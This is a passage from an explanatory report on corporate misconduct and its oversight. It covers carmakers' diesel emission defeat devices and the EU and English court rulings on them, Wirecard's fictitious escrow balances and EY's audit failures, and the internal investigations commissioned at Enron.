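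American law has nearly the same definition and a similar exception, but the duty to disclose devices, which Volkswagen broke, covers legal ones too. The regulator can therefore judge a maker's justification before the car goes on sale, and failing to disclose a device is an offence in itself. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight devices in about 104,000 Jeeps and Ram trucks. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022 and agreed to pay about $300 million. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, agreed without admitting wrongdoing to pay American authorities about $1.5 billion over undisclosed devices in some 250,000 diesels.

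A duty to disclose does not stop a manufacturer that is determined to lie, but it is more useful against one that at least half believes its device is legal, because that manufacturer has to argue its case to someone else.

### What governments found in 2016

After Volkswagen's confession, the German transport ministry set up a commission to find out whether other makers had done the same. The commission and the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves cars in Germany, chose 53 diesel models, mainly based on sales but also on tips about suspicious emissions. Technicians put them through the standard test and variations of it, and also measured their exhaust on the road.

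The commission reported in April 2016 that it had found no other maker with test-detecting software like Volkswagen's. But makers across the industry reduced exhaust cleaning at some temperatures, and the authority doubted that engine protection fully justified this in 22 of the models. Audi, Mercedes, Opel, Porsche and Volkswagen agreed to change the software in about 630,000 cars. These recalls were voluntary, partly because the commission thought the exception was too vaguely worded for anyone to prove that the makers had broken the law.

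Britain tested 37 popular diesels and also found no Volkswagen-style device in other makers' cars. On the road, the older cars averaged 1,135 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and the newer ones 500, both more than six times their laboratory limits of 180 and 80. These results reflect cold, speed and hills together, so they do not show how much of the excess came from temperature windows. In France, Renault acknowledged that some of its cars recirculated exhaust fully only between about 17 and 35 °C.

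Germany also accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device, the timer described earlier. But Italy had approved the cars, and only Italy could withdraw the approval. Its transport ministry defended the company, and the European Commission opened proceedings against Italy in May 2017.

### How the Court of Justice read the exception

The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on the exception in December 2020, in case C-693/18, which came from a French criminal investigation into a carmaker. The company's software recognised the approval test and recirculated more exhaust during the test. According to Bloomberg News' *Volkswagen Loses EU Top Court Ruling in Diesel Scandal* (2020), the court said that only a need to protect the engine from "sudden and exceptional damage" could justify such software. All engines clog and age, and makers can foresee this. The judges reasoned that the ban would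 have no practical effect if makers could turn down the emission controls to prevent ordinary wear.

This left open whether the ban covered a car whose emission controls responded only to the weather. Three Austrian courts had already asked about Volkswagens that met the nitrogen oxide limits only between 15 and 33 °C and, in the Caddy's case, only below 1,000 metres. The update that removed the test-detecting software had introduced this temperature window. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), the German authority had approved the update after concluding it contained no illegal device.

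On 14 July 2022, the court ruled in all three cases that the temperature window was a defeat device. It interpreted "normal" use as real driving in the conditions usual in the EU, where temperatures below 15 °C are common. It also noted that makers had to show that a diesel's nitrogen oxide catalyst could warm up within 400 seconds of a start at −7 °C, so lawmakers had expected exhaust cleaning to work in the cold.

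A maker relying on the exception then had to show that failure of the recirculation valve, its cooler or the soot filter would threaten immediate damage to the engine, serious enough to make the car dangerous to drive. Protecting those parts alone was not enough, because they are separate from the engine. The maker also had to show that no other technical solution existed when the authority approved the car or the device, and it could not dismiss a better one as too expensive. Even a device that met all these conditions was illegal if it operated for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

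In Germany, the average temperature is below 15 °C in nine months of a typical year. A device that reduced exhaust cleaning below 15 °C would therefore operate for most of the year, and under this last condition the maker could not justify it with any evidence about engine damage.

The Caddy's dealer objected that the Austrian court had misunderstood the software. The dealer said the 15 °C referred to air entering the engine, which is about five degrees warmer than the air outside, so recirculation began to fall only at 10 °C outside. On that figure, it is less clear whether the device operated for most of the year. The monthly average is below 10 °C in seven months, but people drive mostly by day, when it is warmer. At 7 °C the car would still have recirculated 80% of the normal amount, and the Court of Justice set no minimum reduction for a device to count as operating. It did not resolve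 the dispute, because in such cases it interprets the law and leaves the facts to the national court.

### Who could enforce the ban

The German authority was unlikely to challenge its own approvals, and Volkswagen had no reason to. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, tried to challenge one in court, but German law normally lets people sue an authority only if it has infringed their own rights. In November 2022, in case C-873/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) ruled that a recognised environmental group must be able to challenge an approval that may break the emissions rules. The judges relied on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to justice in environmental matters, and on the EU's charter of rights, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*.

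The group then won in February 2023, when an administrative court in Schleswig held that the authority had acted unlawfully in approving the temperature window in a Volkswagen Golf update. A higher court largely upheld the decision in September 2025. The group has also sought documents on defeat devices in more than 120 models. According to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH begrüßt Linie des Verwaltungsgerichts Schleswig*, the Schleswig court has rejected a suit by Mercedes, and the documents must be disclosed.

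In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a buyer return a car with software that detected emissions tests, because Volkswagen had deliberately deceived its customers. But in 2021 it held that a temperature window alone did not prove intent to deceive, since the manufacturer might have believed it was legal. Most buyers who sued over temperature windows therefore lost. In March 2023 the EU court ruled in case C-100/21, brought against Mercedes, that buyers have a right to compensation if an illegal device has caused them a loss. According to the Jordan Times article *Top EU court lowers hurdles for diesel claims over illegal software*, the ruling opened the way to a wave of new claims.

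The German court changed its position that June and required buyers to show only negligence, but they could not return the car and could claim only 5 to 15% of its price. The court also accepted that a maker owed nothing if it had made an unavoidable mistake about the law.

Volkswagen relied on this defence in case C-666/23, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in August 2025. One buyer, known as DS, had bought a used Volkswagen for 32,000 euros. In 2017 the company removed the car's test-detecting software with an approved update that also installed a temperature window. The court's *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025) records that Volkswagen called its mistake unavoidable because the German authority would have agreed with it if asked. The court's *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025) explains that even an actual approval is no defence,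 because it does not necessarily mean that the authority has confirmed the maker's view of the device.

The court did allow the 15% limit, as long as the compensation was adequate. DS could therefore receive between 1,600 and 4,800 euros under the German rules. A court may also deduct an amount for the buyer's use of the car, which can reduce the award to nothing after high mileage. Volkswagen expected the ruling to have little effect because few diesel suits were still pending in Germany, according to Claims Journal (2025).

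Some basic questions remain open. In January 2026 an Austrian court asked whether a device is illegal if it weakens one part of the exhaust cleaning but another part makes up for it. The court also asked whether cars had to meet the emission limits on the road as well as in the test, and who must prove what (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-43/26, Volkswagen*, 2026). If judges look at the whole system, a maker could reduce recirculation in the cold as long as AdBlue or another treatment removed the extra pollution.

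### The carmakers' defence

Carmakers point out that they did not hide temperature windows the way Volkswagen hid its test mode. The Caddy's dealer said that every maker of that generation of diesels used one, and that the German authority considered them permissible. Volkswagen installed some of its windows in updates that the authority had examined and approved. A company that follows its regulator's interpretation for years can reasonably complain when a court later adopts a stricter one. The EU court first ruled in December 2020, after makers had sold most of the cars in dispute.

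The makers also say the danger to drivers is real. The dealer and the German government argued that deposits can jam a valve without warning, even in a well-maintained car, and that a sudden loss of power while overtaking can kill. The dealer added that a blocked valve could cause a fire. Both argued that the words "damage" and "Beschädigung", in the English and German versions of the regulation, do not imply anything sudden. They thought a maker needed to use only the normal technology of its day, and that the law should balance cleaner air against cost. In the English litigation, some makers added that recirculating more exhaust would have increased other emissions, including carbon dioxide.

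The argument from approval is weaker than it looks, because the authorities relied heavily on what the makers told them and had no cold test of their own. It is stronger for the updates after 2015, when the German authority knew what to look for and approved the windows anyway. That approval is a good reason not to treat those makers as fraudsters, but it does little to justify leaving buyers with the loss, since the makers had designed the software and knew much more about it than the buyers or the authority did.

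The danger of a jammed valve also does not explain why makers set the temperature limits where they did. Volkswagen gave figures of 10 and 12 °C for some cars, while Renault's limit was about 17 °C. Engines differ, so different limits are not suspicious in themselves, but all of these were below the temperature of the laboratory. A maker that relied on engine protection should have been able to show why its engine became unsafe at the limit it chose. Makers could also reduce the risk. Cockerill describes recirculation systems that take exhaust from behind the soot filter, which leaves fewer deposits but can let ice form. The complaint about strictness is partly fair, but the regulation had always required the device to be necessary for safe operation as well as for protecting the engine.

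### England takes a different view

The English High Court heard the carmakers' arguments at much greater length. About 1.6 million owners had sued, and the judges chose 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Experts examined the software and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. The owners complained of about 40 devices, including temperature windows, reduced exhaust cleaning at high speed and limits on AdBlue. They alleged that only about seven of these recognised the test, and none was the same as Volkswagen's.

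Cockerill rejected most of the claims on 10 July 2026. She held that a defeat device must sense the conditions of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better during it, according to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), an official summary of her judgment. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Since Brexit, English judges need not follow new EU rulings, and she declined to follow *GSMB Invest*. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that she found material flaws in that ruling's reasoning and thought it rested on a factual error by the Austrian court. The Caddy's dealer had made a similar complaint.

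Under her interpretation, the engine-protection exception would rarely apply, because software designed to perform better in a test will rarely be necessary for safety. But the owners' interpretation was also extreme. Cockerill noted that it would ban a device that briefly reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10 °C, and would have made nearly every diesel of the period illegal.

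She also found that, on a wider definition, normal driving would have covered temperatures from 3 to 30 °C, according to Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a later ruling in the same litigation. A window that started to close at 10 °C would therefore have affected normal driving, though the owners would still have had to prove that it made the controls less effective. By the owners' count, 12 of the 20 sample cars would have contained an illegal device. Although Cockerill mostly sided with the makers, she agreed with the EU court that only an immediate risk of damage that made the car hazardous to drive could justify such a device, and she did not accept gradual clogging as an excuse.

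Two devices failed her narrow test. Mercedes had fitted one car with software that controlled the temperature of the engine coolant under the conditions of the European test, on a timer that ran slightly longer than the test. Mercedes's expert could not credibly explain it. The company had removed it with an update in December 2015. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge did not find that it had made the emission controls less effective. Some older Peugeots and Citroëns split each injection of fuel in two when seven conditions were met, all of which occurred in the fastest part of the test. In road tests this mode operated for only one second.

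The owners want to appeal. Constable postponed the damages trial for the other makers but let the case against Mercedes go ahead. Mercedes has told the court that its customers lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. Law360's *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win* reports that the carmakers have asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, and that the owners have warned that their insurance may not cover it.

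### How the exception became normal practice

A carmaker could use a temperature window without forging a document or programming a secret test mode. Its engineers could truthfully say that recirculating exhaust in the cold carried some risk, but they also decided how much extra pollution that risk justified. Their employer had an interest in that decision, because cleaning the exhaust properly in winter could mean better parts, more maintenance or more warranty repairs, while cleaning it less did not affect a test at 20 to 30 °C.

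Between 2009 and 2014, the largest German carmakers, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler, colluded to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Such competition might have pushed some makers to do better. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for the collusion. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

Each approval made the next temperature window easier to defend. The authorities relied on the makers' judgement that a device was necessary, and the makers later cited the approvals as evidence that their judgement was right. This circular reasoning did not require anyone to lie, but no independent party had established the temperature at which an engine was actually in danger. Since May 2016 the EU has required makers to describe and justify each strategy to the approval authority, much as the United States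 already did.

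## Wirecard's invented bank balances, 2015 to 2026

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments, mainly for online shops. Part of this work is called acquiring. The acquirer collects a customer's card payment through the card network and passes it on to the shop, minus a fee. If the shop goes bankrupt before delivering the goods, the acquirer may have to refund the customer. Acquirers need a licence, and Wirecard had none for many countries outside Europe.

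Wirecard said that in those countries it worked through partner firms called third-party acquirers. The main three were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. Supposedly, Wirecard found the shops and looked after them, the partners processed the payments, and Wirecard earned a share of the fees. On paper this business brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later found that the business had probably never existed.

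### Why the profits appeared as cash

A company that invents income must also invent a matching asset. The simplest is a debt owed by a customer who supposedly hasn't paid yet. But an unpaid debt becomes harder to explain as it gets older. If Wirecard had claimed 100 million euros a year from its partners and never received any of it, the partners would have owed 400 million after four years. An auditor would then have asked whether they would ever pay, and Wirecard might have had to write off the debt as a loss.

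Cash doesn't go bad in this way, but a bank can easily confirm how much a company has in its own account. Escrow accounts, in which a trustee holds money on behalf of others, got around both problems. Wirecard said that from December 2015 its partners paid money it had earned into escrow accounts in Singapore, as security in case customers had to be refunded. This gave an innocent reason why Wirecard never spent the money and why the accounts were not in its name.

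Christian Orth, who oversaw audit quality at EY's German firm from 2017, told a parliamentary inquiry that an auditor is more comfortable with cash than with unpaid debts, provided that the cash is real (Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 31. Sitzung*, 2021). The inquiry's chairman, Kay Gottschalk, called the switch from debts to cash a brilliant conjuring trick and asked whether EY had suggested it. Orth said that the auditors responsible at the time had firmly denied this. If the denial was true, EY's role differed from that of Andersen, which had helped to design Enron's Raptors.

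Wirecard borrowed heavily while this money supposedly sat idle. In 2019 it raised 900 million euros through a deal with SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, and another 500 million by selling bonds. Gottschalk told the inquiry that, according to the insolvency administrator, Wirecard's other business had been losing cash since 2016. The loans did not prove fraud, since a company may need to borrow if its cash is locked up as security, but they were a good reason to ask why refunds needed so much security.

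### Three parties who agreed with one another

The trust contract gave Wirecard no right to information from the bank that held the accounts, so EY asked the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services, a small Singapore accounting and secretarial company. Orth said the auditors researched Citadelle's background and checked whether it had ties to Wirecard. They then compared three figures: the amount each partner said it had paid in, the amount Citadelle said it had received, and the balance recorded in Wirecard's books.

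Three matching statements are strong evidence only if they are independent. If each party has a 5% chance of lying, independently of the others, the chance that all three are lying is 1 in 8,000. But it could be close to 5% if the same person recruited all three, because one dishonest arrangement would explain all three statements. Price Waterhouse had made the same mistake in the 1930s, when it accepted letters from McKesson's supposed Canadian suppliers.

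Citadelle's director, R Shanmugaratnam, issued 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). The letters covered more than 1.1 billion euros, well above the balance Wirecard reported for any of those years, so the total probably counts some of the supposed money more than once. James Henry O'Sullivan, a British businessman, instigated five of the letters.

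Shanmugaratnam's brother, Thilagaratnam, had signed seven similar letters for another company, which O'Sullivan owned. Thilagaratnam admitted that he had not checked the company's bank balance or asked what the letters were for, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024).

The money was supposedly held at OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, cites a Financial Times report that EY did not get confirmation directly from OCBC for 2016, 2017 or 2018. EY relied instead on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. A senior auditor at a rival firm said that confirming bank balances was "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

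The table gives the balances as Orth recalled them, with the evidence behind each.

| Accounts for | Escrow balance, in euros | Where it supposedly was | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | just over 400 million | Singapore | Statements from the trustee and the partners, documents from Wirecard |
| 2017 | about 660 million | Singapore | The same |
| 2018 | about 1 billion | Singapore | The same, plus a payment of about 50 million |
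| 2019 | 1.9 billion | Philippines | Letters in the names of two banks, visits to their branches |

The 50 million euros were transferred in December 2018. Orth said that the money stayed where it was sent, and that EY had used the payment as evidence but had not asked for it. Whoever arranged it therefore chose its size and date.

Because of the trust contract, Wirecard could not simply order OCBC to answer, but that does not excuse EY for going without a reply. Citadelle, the supposed account holder, could have given OCBC permission to talk to the auditors. If Citadelle had refused, EY would have had a good reason to qualify its opinion. The conspirators might have forged a reply from OCBC, as somebody later did in Manila, but they would have needed to intercept EY's request or have an accomplice at the bank.

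EY would not have been the first auditor to receive a fake reply. Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, had directed its auditors' requests to an address belonging to one of its own lawyers. Brian Fox, who founded an electronic service for confirming bank balances, told Kahn that auditors often use whatever contact details the client gives them. Standards require them to check that whoever replies has the authority to do so, but he said they rarely do. Fox has a commercial interest in saying this, but the Parmalat case supports him.

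### What the critics found and how the regulator responded

The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015 with a series called "House of Wirecard". In February 2016 short sellers, investors who profit if a share price falls, accused the company of corruption and money laundering in a long report they published anonymously. Later that year a whistleblower made allegations to EY about Wirecard's purchase of companies in India.

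The most damaging documents came from Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office. He had investigated claims that colleagues were forging contracts, and left the company under pressure in 2018. His mother contacted journalists, and the Financial Times published its first articles based on his documents in early 2019.

That March its reporters went to the Philippines to look for Wirecard's partners. One partner's address was a family home, and PayEasy shared an office with a bus company. In October the newspaper published internal lists of customers who supposedly used Al Alam. It had tried to contact 34 of them, and 15 said they had never heard of the firm. Although the reporters had no right to see Wirecard's books, they learned more about the partner business than EY had from years of matching letters, because they contacted people whom Wirecard had not prepared.

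BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, suspected Wirecard's critics of manipulating the market. On 18 February 2019 it banned new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months, its first such ban on a single company's shares. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, and several short sellers. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

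BaFin had some reason to look at the short sellers, who stood to gain from any bad news. It also asked a private body that then checked German companies' accounts to examine Wirecard's, but the company failed before that body had finished. The short sellers' motive did not make their claims false, and BaFin gave the public the impression that they were the main danger. The EU's markets authority found that Germany had supervised Wirecard's financial reporting poorly, according to a note by the Bundestag's research service (2021). In *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), its dissent to the inquiry's report, the far-right AfD also criticised the authorities for not following up the early articles properly.

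### The 2018 audit

EY was still auditing Wirecard's 2018 accounts when the articles about Singapore appeared. On 6 February 2019 the head of EY Germany, Hubert Barth, received a package from a whistleblower making much the same allegations. Orth said the firm took them seriously. It nearly doubled the hours spent on the audit, and forensic specialists did almost a quarter of the work. They monitored a review of employees' e-mails and interviewed managers, including Jan Marsalek, the board member responsible for the Asian business.

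EY concluded that local managers in Singapore had taken part in improper deals, and Wirecard corrected its accounts by about 10 million euros. EY found no evidence against the board in Germany. The auditor approved the accounts and added an unusual note about the allegations. Orth described the note as a warning to the public and argued that an auditor cannot qualify an opinion on suspicion alone.

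By then EY had more than suspicion. It had learned that Wirecard's management board had known about the Singapore allegations since May 2018 and had hired lawyers to investigate them without telling the auditors or the supervisory board. If management had hidden this, it could have hidden other things. EY also knew that people in Wirecard's Singapore office had faked business, while a small Singapore company was supposedly holding a billion euros for Wirecard.

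Orth answered that nobody had yet accused Wirecard of lying about the escrow accounts. EY therefore focused its extra work on the deals named in the allegations, which were worth millions. It again accepted indirect evidence for the escrow balance, which was about a hundred times as large as the correction.

Orth also said that the attitude of others had influenced the auditors. BaFin's ban and complaint matched what Wirecard was telling them, and most bank analysts and rating agencies thought well of the company. But EY was reassured by people who knew less about the escrow accounts than it did. The analysts relied on accounts that EY had approved, and BaFin had not established that the partner business was real.

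### Manila and the test transfer

On 29 January 2020 EY learned that Wirecard had changed its trustee and moved the escrow accounts from Singapore to the Philippines the previous month. EY learned this at a meeting with KPMG, which was carrying out a special audit for Wirecard's supervisory board. The supposed balance had also nearly doubled in a year. "That's when the fire alarm went off for me," Orth said, as quoted by The National.

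EY demanded the new contracts and, this time, confirmations from the banks. On 4 March Martin Dahmen, the partner in charge of the audit, visited the new trustee, a lawyer called Mark Tolentino, at his office in Manila. Dahmen also went to branches of the two banks, BDO and BPI. Marsalek, two KPMG managers, lawyers for the supervisory board and Wirecard employees went with him. Tolentino and employees of both banks confirmed that the accounts existed. Tolentino has denied any part in the fraud.

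The visitors were in real bank branches, but they could not tell by looking whether a branch held 1.9 billion euros for Wirecard. Marsalek was there to explain what they were seeing, as Minkow's escorts had been in Sacramento.

The pandemic soon made travel difficult, and video calls replaced visits. Some German media later reported that actors had played bank employees on these calls, in offices made to look like branches. This is hard to verify, and the fraud did not depend on it. BPI suspended an assistant manager whose signature was on one of the false documents, and BDO blamed a marketing officer. Junior employees like these can supply a genuine letterhead and signature, but they have no authority to confirm a balance.

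EY received letters from both banks, on paper and electronically. Orth said the auditing standards would have allowed the team to stop there. The team continued because of two oddities. The first was in how the letters had come back, for which Wirecard had a good explanation. The second was in one bank's published annual report, which EY could read without Wirecard's permission. The report showed foreign currency risks that seemed too small for a bank holding so many euros.

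On 12 May EY had also asked for 440 million euros, about a quarter of the total, to be sent from Asia to Europe, with 110 million coming from each of four accounts. Its auditing standards did not require this. EY would decide when the money moved, how long it stayed and when it went back. All three partners protested that they would temporarily lose their security. Dahmen told Orth that Marsalek thought the transfer was a good idea.

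The money never arrived, and Wirecard kept giving different reasons. Orth said this strengthened EY's suspicion more than the letters did. The conspirators could easily forge letters, but they could not fake 440 million euros in a European bank, so they could only stall. The sum was also too large to borrow, as they might have done if EY had asked for 50 million.

EY then contacted the banks' top management, which auditors rarely do. On 16 June 2020 it received written replies saying that the confirmations were "spurious" and unauthorised, and that the accounts did not exist. EY told BaFin the same day, and an official answer published by the politician Fabio De Masi records a further report on 17 June. That evening Orth explained the replies to Markus Braun, the chief executive, who insisted it was all a huge misunderstanding and asked, in substance, whether Orth really believed he would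 let somebody steal two billion euros from him.

Wirecard announced on 18 June that EY could not find sufficient evidence for the 1.9 billion euros, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets. Braun resigned the next day, and the company filed for insolvency on 25 June. The Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system.

### Deceived or negligent

In a statement that Kahn quotes, EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving people around the world and argued that even a very thorough audit can miss such a scheme. EY was clearly right in part, since a trustee in Singapore signed false letters and employees in Manila apparently did the same. EY also produced the proof that brought Wirecard down, but it did so by asking people at the banks who had the authority to answer, and it could have tried this at OCBC years earlier.

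In March 2021 the parliamentary inquiry appointed Martin Wambach, an auditor at Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's files. According to Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags*, his team had a month and could read the files only on EY's laptops at EY's Berlin office, on weekdays between eight and six. Team members had to leave their phones at reception and could not download anything, though EY sent copies of some documents on request.

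Wambach's team did not check whether EY had handed over everything or judge any audit as a whole. It assumed that EY had done only the work recorded in its files. This is a normal rule for reviewing auditors, but it may be unfair to EY if its staff made checks without writing them down.

Even under these conditions, Wambach found serious shortcomings in the audits for 2014 to 2016. EY had studied and described the partner business at length, but it missed signs of fraud, did not fully apply professional guidelines and relied on executives' verbal assurances on key points. Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* (2021), citing a person who knew the report, says the report lists about 11 occasions when EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud. During the 2016 audit, EY raised some 20 issues. Wirecard's board answered late, and EY approved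 the accounts without obtaining documents to support the answers.

Wambach wrote a separate report on the 2018 audit, which is harder to defend because it came after the press reports. He found that Wirecard's data were not detailed enough to check individual payments. EY had validated the existence and amount of the revenue "only indirectly", through statements from the partners and the trustee. Those statements contained inconsistencies that could have alarmed EY. It had also not fully examined the payment systems of Senjo and Al Alam.

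That last check might have settled the matter, because real card payments leave millions of records, each of which should match one at a shop and another at a card company. Inventing all those records consistently is far harder than forging a few letters.

EY said its auditors had worked professionally and in good faith. It opposed publication of Wambach's findings, which Parliament had classified as secret. The newspaper Handelsblatt published the first report in November 2021.

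The inquiry had presented its final report in June 2021. The Daily Herald quoted Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat, as saying, "EY could and should have noticed the accounting fraud." She was also defending the finance minister, Olaf Scholz of her own party, whose ministry supervised BaFin. The politicians had reason to blame the auditors, who had their own reason to blame the fraudsters. But Wambach's finding about the letters does not depend on anyone's motives, because Orth described the same procedure himself.

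### Sanctions and claims against EY

APAS, the German authority that supervises auditors, announced in April 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. It fined the firm 500,000 euros and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", which include listed companies and banks. EY could keep its existing clients and challenge the decision in court, as The Independent noted. APAS also fined five auditors between 23,000 and 300,000 euros each, according to The Millennial Source's *Germany’s APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY* (2023).

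Ralf Bose, the head of APAS, lost his job after telling the inquiry in December 2020 that he had bought and sold Wirecard shares that spring, while APAS was already asking questions about EY's audits.

The regulator had not decided whether EY acted intentionally or negligently, according to GRIP's *EY banned and fined by German regulator over Wirecard work*. The distinction affects compensation. For the audits in question, German law capped a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client at 4 million euros per audit, a cap that a 2021 reform raised. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has sued EY for 1.5 billion euros, so he needs to prove more than negligence. Shareholders have no contract with the auditor and generally have to show that it was reckless to the point of being unscrupulous.

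Thousands of Wirecard investors hoped to pursue their claims against EY together, through a procedure in which a court decides the common questions in one model case. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest regional court ruled that claims over EY's audit opinions did not belong in the model case. Investors would therefore have to pursue EY separately, at greater cost, though the ruling did not clear the firm of fault.

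Wirecard's shareholders have little chance of recovering their money from the company. In 2022 a Munich court declared the company's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that shareholders who claim damages must wait until Wirecard's other creditors have been paid in full. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported that about 50,000 shareholders would probably get nothing.

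### The criminal trials

The Singapore trial lasted 26 days, spread over a year and a half. In September 2025 the court convicted Shanmugaratnam of falsifying accounts and O'Sullivan of instigating some of the offences. It found that Shanmugaratnam had meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and had done so to maintain his business relationship with O'Sullivan, Marsalek and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary. On 6 January 2026 the court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Both said they would appeal, according to the Singapore Police Force. Thilagaratnam had already served a four-week sentence for signing letters without checking them.

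The verdict supports EY's claim that a third party lied to it, but doesn't settle whether EY should have believed a letter from a small secretarial company about hundreds of millions of euros.

Braun, Bellenhaus and Wirecard's former chief accountant have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Bellenhaus is the prosecution's main witness and has confirmed the essential points of the charges. He may hope for a shorter sentence in return, so the court needs other evidence to support his testimony. Marsalek fled in June 2020 and is believed to be in Russia. A London court heard in 2025 that he had directed a group of Bulgarians who spied for Russia from Britain.

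Braun still denies the charges and blames Marsalek and others for diverting the profits of a real business. On 14 September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this "speculation" and said that extensive investigations had found no sign of either the business or the embezzlement, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. He also warned the defendants that if the court convicts them, it could confiscate what they earned from the fraud: nearly 39 million euros from Braun, about 6 million from Bellenhaus and more than 600,000 from the chief accountant.

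Even if Braun were right, EY would still have approved balances that did not exist. His version would change who was guilty at Wirecard and would mean that real payments had passed through the partners' systems, where EY could have looked for them.

Braun has been in custody since July 2020. In October 2026 he spoke about Marsalek for the first time since his arrest and said he regretted how he had dealt with him, according to ntv's *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun bereut seinen Umgang mit Marsalek* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reported that the trial had taken more than 300 days in court by early December. The prosecutors have yet to say what sentences they want, and Heute reports that Braun has asked for a full day to make his closing statement. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027.

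## Investigations that suspected firms commissioned, 2001 to 2020

Besides its annual audits, Wirecard paid for three investigations of allegations against it, and it publicly cited two of them as evidence that it had done nothing seriously wrong. Enron and Volkswagen also hired outside investigators. Auditors follow fixed standards, but in these investigations the company and the investigator decide what to examine, who will receive the findings and whether to publish them.

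### Enron's review of the Watkins warning

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She was worried mainly about the Raptors and Fastow's partnerships. She also advised Lay against using Enron's main outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals. Enron's general counsel, a former partner at the firm, hired it anyway.

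Enron and the law firm agreed on a preliminary review to decide whether Watkins's claims justified a full investigation. The lawyers would not second-guess Andersen's accounting advice or analyse every deal in detail, which ruled out most of Watkins's complaints. They read documents and interviewed Watkins, other Enron executives and two Andersen partners, but did not consult independent accountants.

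The lawyers reported orally to Lay and the general counsel in September and in writing on 15 October, the day before Enron announced its losses on the Raptors. They saw no need for a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors, but warned that the deals looked bad and could lead to lawsuits. Enron did not tell the public about the review. In the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Collapse of Enron* (2005), Senator John McCain cites a report that Lay had told employees in September 2001 that Enron's shares were "an incredible bargain".

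Vinson & Elkins told critics it had done the limited job it was given, and its letter did state those limits. But it could have refused a job that left out the main question. In 2006 it paid $30 million to settle claims by Enron's bankruptcy estate, without admitting wrongdoing.

### The wider remit of the Powers committee

Enron's board set up an investigating committee on 28 October 2001, after the SEC had begun asking questions. Two of its three members, the law school dean William Powers and Raymond Troubh, were new to the board. The third, Herbert Winokur, had been a director when the board approved Fastow's partnerships, so only Powers and Troubh took responsibility for the report's judgements on the board.

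The board asked the committee to examine Enron's deals with partnerships run by Fastow and other employees. The committee had its own lawyers and accountants and could question Andersen's advice. It looked at about two dozen deals besides those behind the announced losses, and in three months it worked out how the Raptors had hidden losses. It did so by studying the deals closely and discussing them with independent accountants, both of which Vinson & Elkins had agreed not to do in its earlier review. The committee concluded that the terms of that review had largely determined its result.

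Powers and colleagues also put Michael Kopper's gain at $10 million or more, and found that two other employees had received $1 million each. Senator Byron Dorgan told the hearing that Fastow had invested $25,000 in one deal and taken out $4.5 million 60 days later.

The committee's remit was still narrow compared with Enron's problems. The board did not ask it to explain the bankruptcy, and it did not examine the foreign businesses, the broadband division or the division that had staged the busy trading room in 1998. Fastow, Kopper and the former treasurer, Ben Glisan, refused to answer most or all of its questions, and it saw none of the partnerships' papers. The committee warned that this missing evidence could change its conclusions.

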